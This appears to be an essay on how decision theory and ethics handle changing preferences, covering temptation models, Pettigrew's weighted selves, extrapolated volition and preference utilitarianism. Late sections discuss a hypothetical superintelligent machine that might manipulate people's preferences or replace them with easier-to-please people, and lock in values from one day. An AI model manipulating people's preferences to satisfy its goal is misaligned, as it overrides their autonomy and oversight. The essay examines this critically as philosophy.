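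The key axiom, Set Betweenness, requires that the combination of two menus be no better than the better one and no worse than the worse one. This rules out some ordinary kinds of temptation, as Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009). Suppose Ana is equally likely to crave sugar or salt, doesn't know which it will be, and loses 2 units of utility if she has to resist a craving. If eating fruit gives her 4 units, a menu of fruit and cake is worth 4 − 1 = 3 on average, and so is a menu of fruit and crisps. With all three on the menu, she will have something to resist whatever she craves, so it is worth only 4 − 2 = 2, less than either of the smaller menus.

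These formulas can represent Ana's distrust of her later self, but we can't tell from them exactly what she distrusts. Suppose she can put her savings in a trust that will give them away when she turns seventy, buy a pension she can never give away, or keep the money and decide at seventy. We score each menu by the highest value of any option on it under a generous taste, minus the highest value under a miserly one. Under the generous taste, giving is worth 2 and hoarding 0, and under the miserly taste, giving is worth 0 and hoarding 1.

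| Menu | Best for generous taste | Best for miserly taste | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (she must give) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pension (she must hoard) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Keep the money and decide | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ana prefers the trust to deciding later. On Gul and Pesendorfer's reading, she would certainly give the money away at seventy, but resisting the urge to hoard it would lower her utility by 1. On another reading, she might become either generous or miserly, and today she wants her future self to get her way only if she is generous. The two readings assign the same number to every menu, so we can't tell from Ana's preferences among menus whether she expects to keep her values under strain or fears losing them.

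The difference affects whose interests count. Gul and Pesendorfer stress that preferences in their model don't change between periods, so removing a temptation unambiguously makes the person better off. They contrast this with an approach Robert Strotz introduced in 1955, in which the later self has different preferences. Removing an option then can't be a clear improvement, because it makes the later self worse off. But if the person in Gul and Pesendorfer's model always gives in to temptation, she behaves exactly like the person in Strotz's. Ana therefore can't tell from a ranking of menus whether the trust protects her from a weakness or overrules a later self with different values.

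Observing what she does at seventy would help. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), Ahn and Sarver combine a person's choice of menus with her later choices from them. They determine when the tastes anticipated by someone who values flexibility match the ones she later acts on. If they match, the two sets of choices together reveal how likely she thought each taste was and how strong it is. The paper also describes someone who completely overlooks a taste she turns out to have.

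### Did her tastes change at all?

We wouldn't need any of this if people's basic tastes never changed, which is what the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They complain that economists stop looking for an explanation once they attribute a change in behaviour to a change in taste. On their theory, people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they really want, rather than wanting the goods themselves.

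Someone who grows fonder of music, for example, wants musical appreciation, and listening makes her better at producing it. Stigler and Becker call this skill a form of "consumption capital". Suppose an hour of listening gives Ana 1 unit of appreciation at thirty-five and 3 units at seventy. A unit that used to take her an hour now takes twenty minutes. If she used to choose 2 units a day and now chooses 12 because each takes less time, she listens for four hours a day instead of two. Her utility function over appreciation and everything else hasn't changed, though we would say that she has acquired a taste for music.

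Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria each dose produces. If a dose that once gave an addict 1 unit of euphoria now gives half a unit, and he cuts back from 6 units of euphoria to 4, his heroin use still rises from 6 doses to 8. Stigler and Becker conclude that heavy use grows because people's demand for euphoria doesn't respond much to its price. They infer that a tax will do little to reduce harmful addictions like this one, but will have a larger effect on beneficial ones like music.

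This theory would make it easy to fold Ana's later values into her present utility function. They wouldn't need their own place in it, since her older self would want the same basic things and would just be better or worse at producing them. The theory is plausible for some kinds of development. For example, Ana may always have wanted to comfort people in trouble, and years of volunteering at a hospital will make her good at it.

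The theory is much less plausible for Bostrom's parents, who come to care about their child for its own sake and might give up every pleasure of parenthood to save it. We could suppose that they always wanted something called attachment, and that a child lets them produce a lot of it, but the theory would then describe what they do without describing what they care about.

Philosophers have also objected that the theory replaces one unexplained change with another. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) considers models in which all changes of preference come from new information and models in which some don't, and argues that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. If the only evidence of Ana's growing "kindness capital" is that she has become kinder, the term just redescribes the change. The objection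 is weaker for music, because we can measure hours of practice separately from taste, and the theory predicts how listeners will respond to prices.

Dietrich and List (2011) argue in *A model of non-informational preference change* that fixed preferences and new information can't account for all the effects of experience. Someone might stop caring whether a policy helps the poor and start caring about luxury, without forgetting anything they knew about poverty. In their model, only some features of an option motivate a person at a given time, and her preferences can change when different features start to motivate her, even if she learns nothing new. Such a shift is closer to what we usually mean by a change in values than a change in the cost of producing satisfaction is. However, explaining how Ana's preferences change doesn't show whether she should welcome the change.

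### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

Changes of taste can also follow a stable pattern. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how to describe human preferences to an AI, gives examples in *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*. Someone might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or prefer oranges only after eating apples all week. A utility function can rank histories that include the day or recent meals, so the person's ranking stays the same while her favourite fruit changes.

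Armstrong then considers someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but mistakenly expects to want apples again. If we ask her today what she wants to eat tomorrow, she will wrongly say apples. He treats this as a strong practical argument for assessing people's preferences over time instead of at a single moment. He adds that, in theory, a present preference could still cover the case if she now wants to be able to follow her tastes as they change.

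That preference gives her a reason to put off buying tomorrow's fruit, but only if she has some doubt about her forecast. If she is certain that she will want apples, Kreps's formula assigns no value to also having oranges on the menu. She can plan for a taste for oranges only if she includes it among the possibilities. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that many people have a strong wish to follow their "illegible whims", and said they hadn't seen anyone model it well. Whims are easier to model in the fruit example because they can take only two forms, and we can list both.

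Folding works in these cases only because Ana already has a list of the tastes or values she might come to have and an attitude to each. When she wants to become kinder, the list can be just "kind" and "not kind", and she favours "kind". In Kreps's formula she wants to satisfy every taste on the list, whereas with the trust she wants to satisfy her future self if she is generous and frustrate her if she is a miser. But Ana originally hoped to care at seventy about better things that she can't yet name, so she can't list them or have an attitude to each.

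## What if your future values cannot be foreseen, or would be rejected now?

Ana's trust would let her bind her older self on her own, whereas a young man in a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit relies on his wife to bind his. Pettigrew (2018) retells the story in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and names the man Pyotr. He is a nineteenth-century Russian count and socialist who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He wants the land to go to the peasants who farm it, but he has watched other young socialists turn conservative with age and fears that he will too. So he signs a document that will transfer the land to the peasants, arranges that only his wife can cancel it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, his father dies and Pyotr asks her to cancel the transfer.

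Parfit thought that she should refuse. This is puzzling, because the person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. If Ana promises Marco a lift and he tells her he would rather walk, she is free to stay at home. Parfit argued that the young and the old Pyotr are, in a sense that matters for ethics, different people. If so, the old Pyotr cannot release his wife from her promise to the young one, just as Marco cannot release Ana from a promise she made to Inês.

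Folding in handles the young man's plan easily. His utility function ranks histories in which the peasants get the land above those in which they don't, whatever he later wants, and he maximises it by signing the document. But the old Pyotr also has a present utility function, which ranks those histories in the opposite order. Neither man has misapplied his own function. Changing his mind wasn't irrational either, on Southan, Ward and Semler's view that dropping a goal breaks no rule about means and ends. His wife can know both functions perfectly and still not know which one she should act on.

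### The artist who becomes a banker

The conflict between earlier and later values arises even if we only want to know how well someone's life is going. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, considers a struggling artist who might drift into banking, acquire a banker's values and succeed. Besides preferences about his situation, the artist has what Voorhoeve calls extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and the values he has in it. Voorhoeve assigns 1 to the best combination and 0 to the worst, and scores the others by offering lotteries, as we did for Bangkok. Staying a struggling artist scores 0.8 by the artist's present values, while becoming a successful banker with a banker's values scores 0.3. The banker's life scores 1 by the values he would have as a banker.

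If we judged each life by the values he would have while living it, we would ignore his present interest in what he comes to care about. We would compare 0.8 with 1 and conclude that banking improves his life. Helping him keep his love of art would count for less than giving him values he could satisfy more easily.

If we instead judge both lives by his present values, we compare 0.8 with 0.3, and banking makes his life worse. But once he is a contented banker, we would have to tell him that he is badly off by standards he no longer accepts. If somebody then turned him back into an artist against his wishes, we would have to count that as good for him.

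Voorhoeve argues that a compromise would combine the faults of both methods. Suppose the man is an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten, and we average the two sets of values, weighting each by how long he holds it. Evening classes in art appreciation could then improve the banker's life even though he sees no value in them.

This dilemma doesn't arise with every change of taste. Someone who cares only about pleasure can switch from fish to steak and still judge every meal by the same standard. Ana's wish for good routes doesn't remove the dilemma, because Voorhoeve assumes that nobody has coerced or manipulated the artist.

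Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare with a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, family life and the means to develop the values one wants. This is a sensible way for a government to compare its citizens' welfare, but it is less useful to the artist choosing a career, since he may want to give his own view of art more weight than a public standard could.

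### A say for every self

Pettigrew defends a compromise of the kind that Voorhoeve rejects, but as a rule for making choices, not as a measure of welfare. He treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on the group's behalf. The utility of a history h is then

U(h) = w₁u₁(h) + w₂u₂(h) + … + wₙuₙ(h),

where uᵢ is the utility function she has at time i in that history, and the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. If she doesn't know which history will result from a choice, she takes the expected value of U, using her present beliefs. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with selves in place of relatives, and it also requires a common scale for their utilities.

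In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Police work demands more conformity than she likes, but she knows that training for it would probably make her value conformity more. She has one past, one present and one future self, with the following utilities.

| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
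| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If her future self has weight w, the police career is worth

2(1 − w) + 18w = 2 + 16w,

and the conservation career is worth 6. She should join the police if w is more than ¼. Equal weights would give the police career about 7.3, but if she gave her future self a weight of only ⅕, it would be worth 5.2 and she should turn it down.

Following Parfit, Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to, including those with similar values. He applies this to Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity now but expects that in retirement he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew argues that Fernando doesn't have to defer to his retired self just because that self feels very strongly, since more extreme values would be further from his present ones and so get less weight.

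This is right only if the weight falls fast enough. Suppose Fernando now prefers donating by 2 units, and his retired self will prefer keeping the money by D units. If the retired self's weight is 1/(1 + D) and the present self has the rest, he donates however large D is. But if the weight is 1/(1 + √D), he keeps the money whenever D is more than 4.

Pettigrew thinks your past preferences can matter too, at least where an earlier self made sacrifices that benefit you now. If Ana had gone without holidays throughout her twenties to pay for a music school, she might owe her younger self something even after losing interest in music. The philosopher Richard Brandt, by contrast, thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what you wanted ten years ago.

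Choosing whatever you will later be glad you chose fails as a rule, because you may be glad whichever option you choose. Pettigrew gives the example of choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, when either would absorb you so much that you would prefer having read it. Suppose that after reading the bleak novel you would give it a 2 and the cheerful one a 1, while after reading the cheerful novel you would give it an 8 and the bleak one a 3. The rule allows either choice, even though the cheerful novel would leave you with 8 and the bleak one with only 2.

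Pettigrew also discusses Deborah, who wants to conceive but has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she is glad she didn't wait. Few people would consider this a good reason to conceive now, since she would be relying on a preference that only that choice would produce.

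### Are the weights one more preference?

Someone who favours folding in can reply that Ana's present utilities already include how much consideration she wants to give her values at other times. Pettigrew accepts this reply for anyone who thinks that a utility function merely summarises a person's preferences. But he thinks that utilities measure real features of a person's mind, and he distinguishes two kinds. Local utilities measure what Aneri values at a given time, such as her present lukewarm attitude to conformity. Decision-making utilities are the ones she should use to choose after taking her other selves into account. In the formula, each uᵢ is local and U is decision-making.

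U is still a function over histories, so it can formally include Ana's future values, but that leaves open what determines their weights. Suppose Ana gives her seventy-year-old self no weight and spends all her savings at thirty-five. If the weights only record what she wants, she has made no mistake. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his view, Pettigrew says that something like a moral duty requires a person to give some weight to future selves whom her choice affects, and to past selves to whom she owes gratitude. The duty permits a wide range of weights. Ana's present preferences can set the weights within that range, but she may not prefer weights outside it. A weight of zero would then be wrong even if she were happy with it, so a preference could be part of her utility function without being justified.

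Appealing to a higher-order preference instead of a duty may not settle the matter. Pettigrew describes someone who would rather remain childless but would also rather be a person who preferred having children. The second preference may change along with the first, and we would then need a third to choose between the old second preference and the new one. Pettigrew also sides with the common argument in seeing no reason why a preference should always win just because it is higher-order. If you love reality television and wish you loved Handel, you could make your preferences consistent by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish.

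### Values that Ana cannot list

Aneri and Pyotr can at least describe the values they may come to have. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people often have to choose without being able to do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives her main example, becoming a parent. Before you have a child you can't know what being a parent will be like, and having one often reorganises your deepest preferences around the child. Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because you can't tell how good the new life would seem to you as you are now, or how your preferences will change.

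Pettigrew's answer is to treat your own future utilities as one more thing you are uncertain about. Suppose Ana is thinking of adopting. She learns that of people like her, seven in ten come to value being a parent at 10 and three in ten at −5, on a scale where staying childless is worth 4. If she gives all the weight to her later self, adopting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5,

so she should adopt. Paul objects that Ana would be deferring to other people's utilities and would end up alienated from her own decision. Sarah Moss objects that statistics of this kind don't give her knowledge of her chances, which Moss thinks she needs in order to act on them. Pettigrew replies that by this standard we would rarely know the chance of rain either, since hardly anyone knows all the causes of it.

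Paul suggests that Ana instead ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can want that today without predicting anything, so the wish fits easily into her present utility function. But it doesn't express her hope for better values, because discovering that she had become cruel would also satisfy it.

Surveys might help Ana with parenthood, because so many people have become parents, but they are less help with values she can't name. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) summarises Agnes Callard's account of how people pursue such values, which she calls aspiration. For example, someone may want to appreciate fine cooking before they can taste what is good about it. They act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Their grasp improves as they learn, so they can guide themselves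 towards a value they couldn't fully describe at the start.

Ammann argues that such changes are unavoidable. Human minds have limited resources, so nobody starts life with a representation of everything they will ever meet. People keep meeting situations they have never considered and at first have no attitude to. Reliable contraception, for example, raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs may raise more. According to Ammann, you can form an attitude to something genuinely new only if your values change, whether you replace a value, add one or refine one you already have.

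Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer the objection that a later attitude was latent all along. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might come to believe that a state needs a monopoly on force to keep violence down. If her experiences determine which view she adopts, her present values don't already contain it.

The child's case supports Ammann's conclusion better than cases of novelty do, because existing values can apply to new things. We could use the polite guest's utility function to predict what he would do with a slice of cake that nobody had yet put on the plate. Similarly, Ana's concern about suffering could extend to an animal she had never heard of without any change in her values. But the child's dislike of violence can develop into two incompatible views, neither of which misapplies it. Stigler and Becker would look for a deeper taste that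 stays fixed, but Ammann thinks this explains too little. Knowing that a man who learned to love poetry had always wanted pleasure wouldn't help us predict whether he will come to like jazz.

Ana's utility function may have no number for a history in which she ends up with values she can't describe today. The last of the four ingredients that F combines into U_now(h) is what she later wants. If she can describe those later values today, she can compare histories that contain them, and her comparisons determine F. But suppose two histories differ only in which values she ends up with, and she can't describe either set today. She doesn't prefer either history, and she isn't indifferent between them, because she has no view about them. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and the representation theorems don't apply. We could have F add 10 whenever she ends up with values she can't describe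 today, or subtract 10, and either version would agree with every preference she has.

This affects only some of her wishes about her later values. She can know what a bad route is without knowing where it leads, so the term r·B(h) can stay in her utility function. So can s·S(h), provided she is willing to satisfy her older self whatever that self wants. But the wish to have *better* values needs a term for how good ℓ is, and that term is undefined for values outside L.

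A woman deciding whether to move abroad could assign a single number, c, to ending up with any values she can't now imagine. Suppose staying in her home town is worth 5. If she moves, she has an 80 per cent chance of ending up with values she can imagine now, which is worth 4, and a 20 per cent chance of ending up with values she can't. Moving is then worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2c, so she should go if c is more than 9. This gives her a way of choosing, but it treats all the values she can't imagine as equally good, whether they are a saint's or a torturer's.

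### Whatever I would want on reflection

A more promising repair is for Ana to base her present utility function on what she would judge after reflection. She can't say today how good an unfamiliar value is, but she might be able to after learning more and thinking for longer. Let R(h) be the number she would give a history h after reflection of a kind she endorses, and let U_now(h) = R(h). Her present utility function is then defined without a list of her possible later values, even though she doesn't yet know R(h).

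Philosophers and AI researchers call what a person would want after such reflection her extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, introduces it with a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. You find only lemonade and bring it because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was there. This example extrapolates by supposing that a person knows more facts. The other ways are to suppose that she has considered more arguments or understands herself better. Arbital compares the result to the number of grains of sand on a beach, which is definite even though nobody has counted them.

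The extrapolation starts from the person's mind as it is now. A pill that made you think murder is right would not make murder right, because we don't start the extrapolation again from your drugged mind. This explains why Ana can object to someone slipping a drug into her coffee, however happy it would make her. Starting from the present mind doesn't automatically help Pyotr's wife. Long reflection might lead the young man and the old one to the same view of the land, which would settle the matter. If it doesn't, she must choose between two extrapolated volitions instead of two utility functions.

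The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to all of humankind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should begin by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people could block a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

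This is a wish about a process, and its content is left almost entirely for the process to find. Yudkowsky therefore named three signs that an extrapolation is becoming unreliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If it is a matter of chance whether you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You have it if you would reject a banana once you got it and complain if you didn't.
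- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are today. At a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

Pettigrew's Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel, illustrates muddle. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so far that she will wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Ana's hope for values she can't yet name is mainly a problem of distance. Yudkowsky would make it easier for distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If spread and muddle became too great, he would have the machine stop or ask its programmers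 instead of guessing.

Ana could adopt a similar rule for herself. She might avoid doing anything irreversible that her wiser self could regret, without trying to guess what that self would want her to do. Yudkowsky recommends even more caution when people extrapolate each other's wishes. If a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, you shouldn't claim to be acting on his real wishes.

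The main difficulty is that different ways of reflecting may lead Ana to different values. Suppose ten years of working abroad would convince her that the family's money should go to strangers in need, while ten years of nursing relatives would convince her that it should stay in the family. She would learn more either way, and afterwards she would be glad of the route she had taken. After working abroad, she would assign a utility of 10 to giving the money to strangers and 4 to keeping it in the family. After nursing relatives, she would reverse those numbers. "Whatever I would want on reflection" then describes two utility functions. Averaging them equally gives each option 7, which doesn't settle which to choose, and any other weighting would need its own justification.

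Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, uses this kind of disagreement to argue against the view that idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for a person. Ana could say that only the kind of reflection she endorses counts, and Yudkowsky's definition has a similar clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This helps if she now endorses just one kind. If she endorses several, she needs a way to choose between them, like a family that needs a rule for choosing rules. Carlsmith adds that even if her present attitudes did pick out one procedure, it isn't clear why her opinions about procedures should have so much more authority than her opinions about strangers and families. Pettigrew makes a similar complaint about higher-order preferences.

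Carlsmith imagines choosing between creating the favourite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself and creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies for himself, but he would have to take the other world on trust. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that idealisation provides no privileged standard. You can be wrong about how to get what you already value, as when you want a diamond but pick the wrong box. Beyond such mistakes, you can choose how far to defer to hypothetical versions of yourself, but at some point you have to decide for yourself who to be.

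This conclusion leaves part of the repair intact. Ana can rank one history above another whenever every kind of reflection she endorses would lead her to do so. All these kinds of reflection might lead her to condemn a life of cruelty, for instance, even if they led her to different views about charity. The resulting ranking is consistent but has gaps, so no single utility function represents it exactly. A defender of folding in could fill the gaps arbitrarily, but the function would then include rankings that neither Ana nor any of her wiser selves need share.

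### A fixed goal with room to change

One could also question whether people have fixed values for reflection to uncover. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, an essay about the danger of certain AI systems, nostalgebraist (2022) uses the term "wrapper-mind" for a mind whose reasoning always serves one fixed goal and can never revise it. The essay denies that humans are like this. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses, a branch of physics, at thirty. These changes don't require the eight-year-old to understand the later interests. A wrapper-mind would instead use its growing knowledge to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship forever.

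nostalgebraist's explanation is that we value things in the world as we understand it, so our values have to be open to revision when our understanding changes. A mother may say that she loves her child unconditionally. But if a machine could turn the child's mind into Napoleon's, she might discover a condition that she had never thought of. A commenter on the essay suggested that her love wouldn't have changed at all in that case. She would simply have described it more accurately. That is plausible for the mother, but it is harder to believe that a love of spin glasses was in the eight-year-old all along.

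Charlie Steiner, another commenter, replied that if you want values to develop, you can build development into the goal. The system would still be equivalent to one with a fixed goal, but he saw no harm in that. His reply is correct as a point about representation, but we learn little from it, because the creature that just twitches is also equivalent to a system with a fixed goal.

A more substantial defence of fixed goals begins with the point that a goal can leave a great deal open. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible wouldn't need them to lie still, since their number would stay the same while they moved about. Similarly, a utility function could give the same top score to an enormous range of histories in which people change, form new relationships and reorganise their societies. It would give low scores only to histories that turned into nightmares. For Ana, a simple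 version would be

U_now(h) = 1 if I develop freely and nothing terrible happens in h, and U_now(h) = 0 otherwise.

This function never changes, and it rules out some histories. It shows that a fixed goal can still allow people's lives to change. However, it ranks all histories that score 1 equally, including one in which Ana becomes wise and one in which she becomes merely harmless, so it can protect her hope for better values but does not represent it.

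Ana also has to decide today what counts as terrible, so nostalgebraist's worry about the eight-year-old applies to that part of the function. Arbital makes a similar point about the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligent machine to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. If they had listed terrible outcomes, they might have included dying peacefully in old age. Ana can reasonably rule out torture permanently, but if she also ruled out ever losing interest in music, she could be preventing a change she would later recognise as an improvement.

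## Does caring about satisfied preferences give a reason to change them?

Ana also wants her older self to get whatever she wants then, and she can bring this about by acquiring values that are easy to satisfy. For example, instead of saving for thirty years to travel at seventy, she could learn to love daytime television.

Her wish for Marco to get what he wants has the same loophole. Suppose he runs a restaurant but wants to teach, and Ana's utility rises by 10 if his job matches what he wants. Paying for his teacher training would lower her utility by 6. But she is very persuasive, and a few long dinners, which would lower it by 1, would leave him happy to keep running the restaurant.

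| Ana's plan | Marco's job | What he wants | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Restaurant | To teach | 0 |
| Pay for the training | Teaching | To teach | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Talk him round | Restaurant | The restaurant | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Persuading Marco to change his desire scores much higher, and the arithmetic is correct. The function assigns 10 to any history in which his job matches his desire, however the match came about.

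Ana could subtract a penalty for manipulating her brother. But a big enough gain outweighs any finite penalty, as it did with her promise to accept the arbitrator's decision, and here she can increase the gain herself. If the 10 measures how strongly Marco wants his job, and she could make him want the restaurant with a strength of 30, persuading him would score 29. If she ruled out manipulation altogether, she would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. Telling him truthfully that the town's teachers are miserable might count if she mentions it only to save money.

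Ana may also have misstated what she values. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) describe a debate in which Jan Österberg argued that value lies in people's preferences being satisfied, and Wlodek Rabinowicz that it lies in the things people prefer. On Rabinowicz's view, Marco's wish to teach seems to make his teaching valuable, and talking him out of the wish doesn't result in his teaching. But once he wanted the restaurant, the restaurant would be valuable instead. Ana still has to decide whether to go by his wishes before the dinners or after them.

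### The pop star, the fox and the pill

Preference utilitarians hold that an act is right if it satisfies people's preferences as much as possible overall. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that this leaves open whether to do so by changing the world or by changing the preferences. Changing the preferences sometimes seems right. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, her parents should try to interest her in something else, such as painting or sport. If a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one prefers the sea while the other prefers the mountains, one of them has to change their preference before both can be satisfied.

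Zinke then imagines a preference adjustment machine. It deletes all the unsatisfied preferences of anyone who plugs in, and gives them the strongest possible desire for whatever is already the case. For example, if the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, they will want it to have died on a Tuesday. Everyone who plugged in would have all their preferences satisfied, so a preference utilitarian who doesn't mind whether we change the world to fit people's preferences or change their preferences to fit the world should plug in the whole population.

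An obvious way to avoid this is to satisfy the preferences people actually have, and to change them only when satisfying them is impossible. The teenager's parents could then carry on, and the machine would stay switched off. Zinke suggests this principle but doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, it can't matter which preferences were there first. The principle seems to rest on autonomy, which is a different value from satisfaction. It also doesn't help Ana decide what to do about wishes that are possible but ruinously expensive.

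People often adjust their preferences to what is available. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called the results "adaptive preferences". In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. For a utilitarian, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But as Elster observed, the fox stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them. Elster also argued that if people's preferences adapted without limit, the instruction to satisfy them would be useless, because they would end up satisfied whatever we did.

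Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want what they can have, as Stoics and Buddhists do. He called this character planning, and contrasted it with changes that happen behind a person's back. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, shows that this contrast is hard to define. Being conscious of the change can't be what matters, since there is nothing wrong with desires like hunger and sleepiness, which hardly anyone consciously cultivates. It is also not enough for the change to be guided by a higher-order preference. A woman brought up to obey her husband may want to stop resenting the washing-up, but she seems more autonomous if she keeps the resentment.

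Colburn answers that adaptive preferences come from covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he knew he was doing so only because they were out of reach. Ana's dinners would be covert in this sense if they could win Marco over only while he didn't know her plan. This is a sensible test for persuasion, but it is less useful against methods that work just as well when everybody knows about them.

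St. Jules's *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a case from the philosopher Richard Arneson in which the method is a pill. A man is happily devoted to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would make him abandon all of them and spend his life blissfully reading about science. His lifetime well-being would rise on every general measure, even after subtracting the frustration of his old desires. He understands this but doesn't want the pill.

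St. Jules thinks that taking the pill would be worse for the man. One might reply that he is neglecting his future feelings, like someone who won't save for old age. But the person who doesn't save will grow old anyway, whereas the man who refuses the pill will never have those feelings. Another reply is that the pill would be good for him but wrong to force on him. St. Jules finds it odd to protect someone, for his own sake, from something that would make his life better.

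Arneson thought that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then seem to have no reason, for the friend's sake, to keep the pill out of his coffee.

### Whose idea of a good life?

Ana could avoid the loophole by caring about Marco's good instead of his satisfaction. She might draw up a list that includes his health, his friendships and his free time, and help him to get more of each. The restaurant would then have to be good for him by the standards of the list, and making him love it wouldn't be enough. (If the list included contentment, she could again produce that by changing his tastes.)

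But Marco may not want what is on Ana's list. Say she has some money to spend on him, and he would rather she gave it to flood defences in a town he will never visit. He is well informed, and no amount of reflection would change his mind. If she buys him a holiday for his own good, she is imposing her idea of a good life on him. Counting only his personal preferences wouldn't help, because his wish about the town isn't one of them. Ana can at least claim to be right about what is good for him if there are objective facts about what is good for people, but if what is good depends in the end on somebody's attitudes, she is just putting hers ahead of his.

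Suppose she instead defers to what people would want on reflection, and counts everyone's wishes. She might then have to cover an empty valley in concrete rather than feed a hungry village, if enough people on the other side of the world wanted it, even though they would never see the valley or hear what happened to it. If enough of them wanted someone to suffer, she might have to arrange that too. She could refuse to count cruel or pointless wishes, but then she would be using her own standards again.

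Some imposition seems the lesser evil. Ana can keep it mild by offering Marco only help he would be glad to have, even when he would have preferred something else. But this means accepting that her concern for him is partly a concern for things she thinks worth having, whether or not he agrees.

### Judging by what people want now

A simpler fix is to score every plan by what Marco wants today. Paying for the training still gives Ana 4. Persuading him to change his mind now gives her −1, because doing so lowers her score by 1 and he doesn't get to teach. She has no reason to persuade him, since his new preference wouldn't count.

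A change of mind that Marco reached by himself wouldn't count either. Suppose Ana expects that in ten years he may come to prefer the restaurant for good reasons of his own. By today's standard, helping him stay there would be a mistake, so she should put the money in a trust that can pay only for teacher training, before her future self can give in to his new preference.

Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, described this difficulty on a larger scale. A participant in another forum had asked in 2007 whether preference utilitarians wouldn't find it easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai considered three goals for a superintelligent machine:

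- If it adds up the utilities of everyone who exists at any time in a history, it may replace us with people who are easier to please, or persuade us that things are fine as they are.
- If it counts only the people who exist when it makes a decision, it loses that incentive, but its goal changes whenever somebody is born or dies.
- If it can modify itself, it should see that coming, and switch to counting for ever only the people who were alive at the moment of the switch.

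The switch makes the machine consistent, but it also makes the whole future depend on the preferences of the people alive on one day. One commenter was untroubled by this, since many of those people care about future generations. That would help future generations only in the ways those people cared about, and they might care about their descendants' comfort but not about what their descendants wanted.

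Another commenter thought that only a badly programmed machine would make the switch. "Count whoever exists at the time" and "count whoever existed on day one" are different functions, so a machine that had the first as its goal wouldn't trade it for the second. This is right if the machine judges each future decision by the preferences people will have at the time. But then it again has a reason to influence who those people will be and what they will prefer.

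Wei Dai also mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's idea of counting everyone, including people who might have existed but never will. A commenter pointed out that giving equal weight to every possible utility function would achieve nothing, because each has an exact opposite that cancels it out.

### Counting only changes that people would endorse

A ban on changing Marco's preferences seems too strict because he might welcome some changes. He may want to hear good arguments about his career but not want his sister to wear him down over dinner. Ana could use his preferences about his own preferences to decide which changes she may help bring about.

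Zinke argues that this protects him less than one might expect. Ana could first remove his preference that nobody tamper with his wishes. He would then have no objection left when she changed what he thinks about teaching. If he had preferences about preferences at infinitely many levels, she would have to change all the relevant ones at once. The only wish she couldn't remove without violating it is one that refers to itself, such as a wish that nobody interfere with this very wish. Even that violation might be outweighed by the satisfaction gained from changing his preferences.

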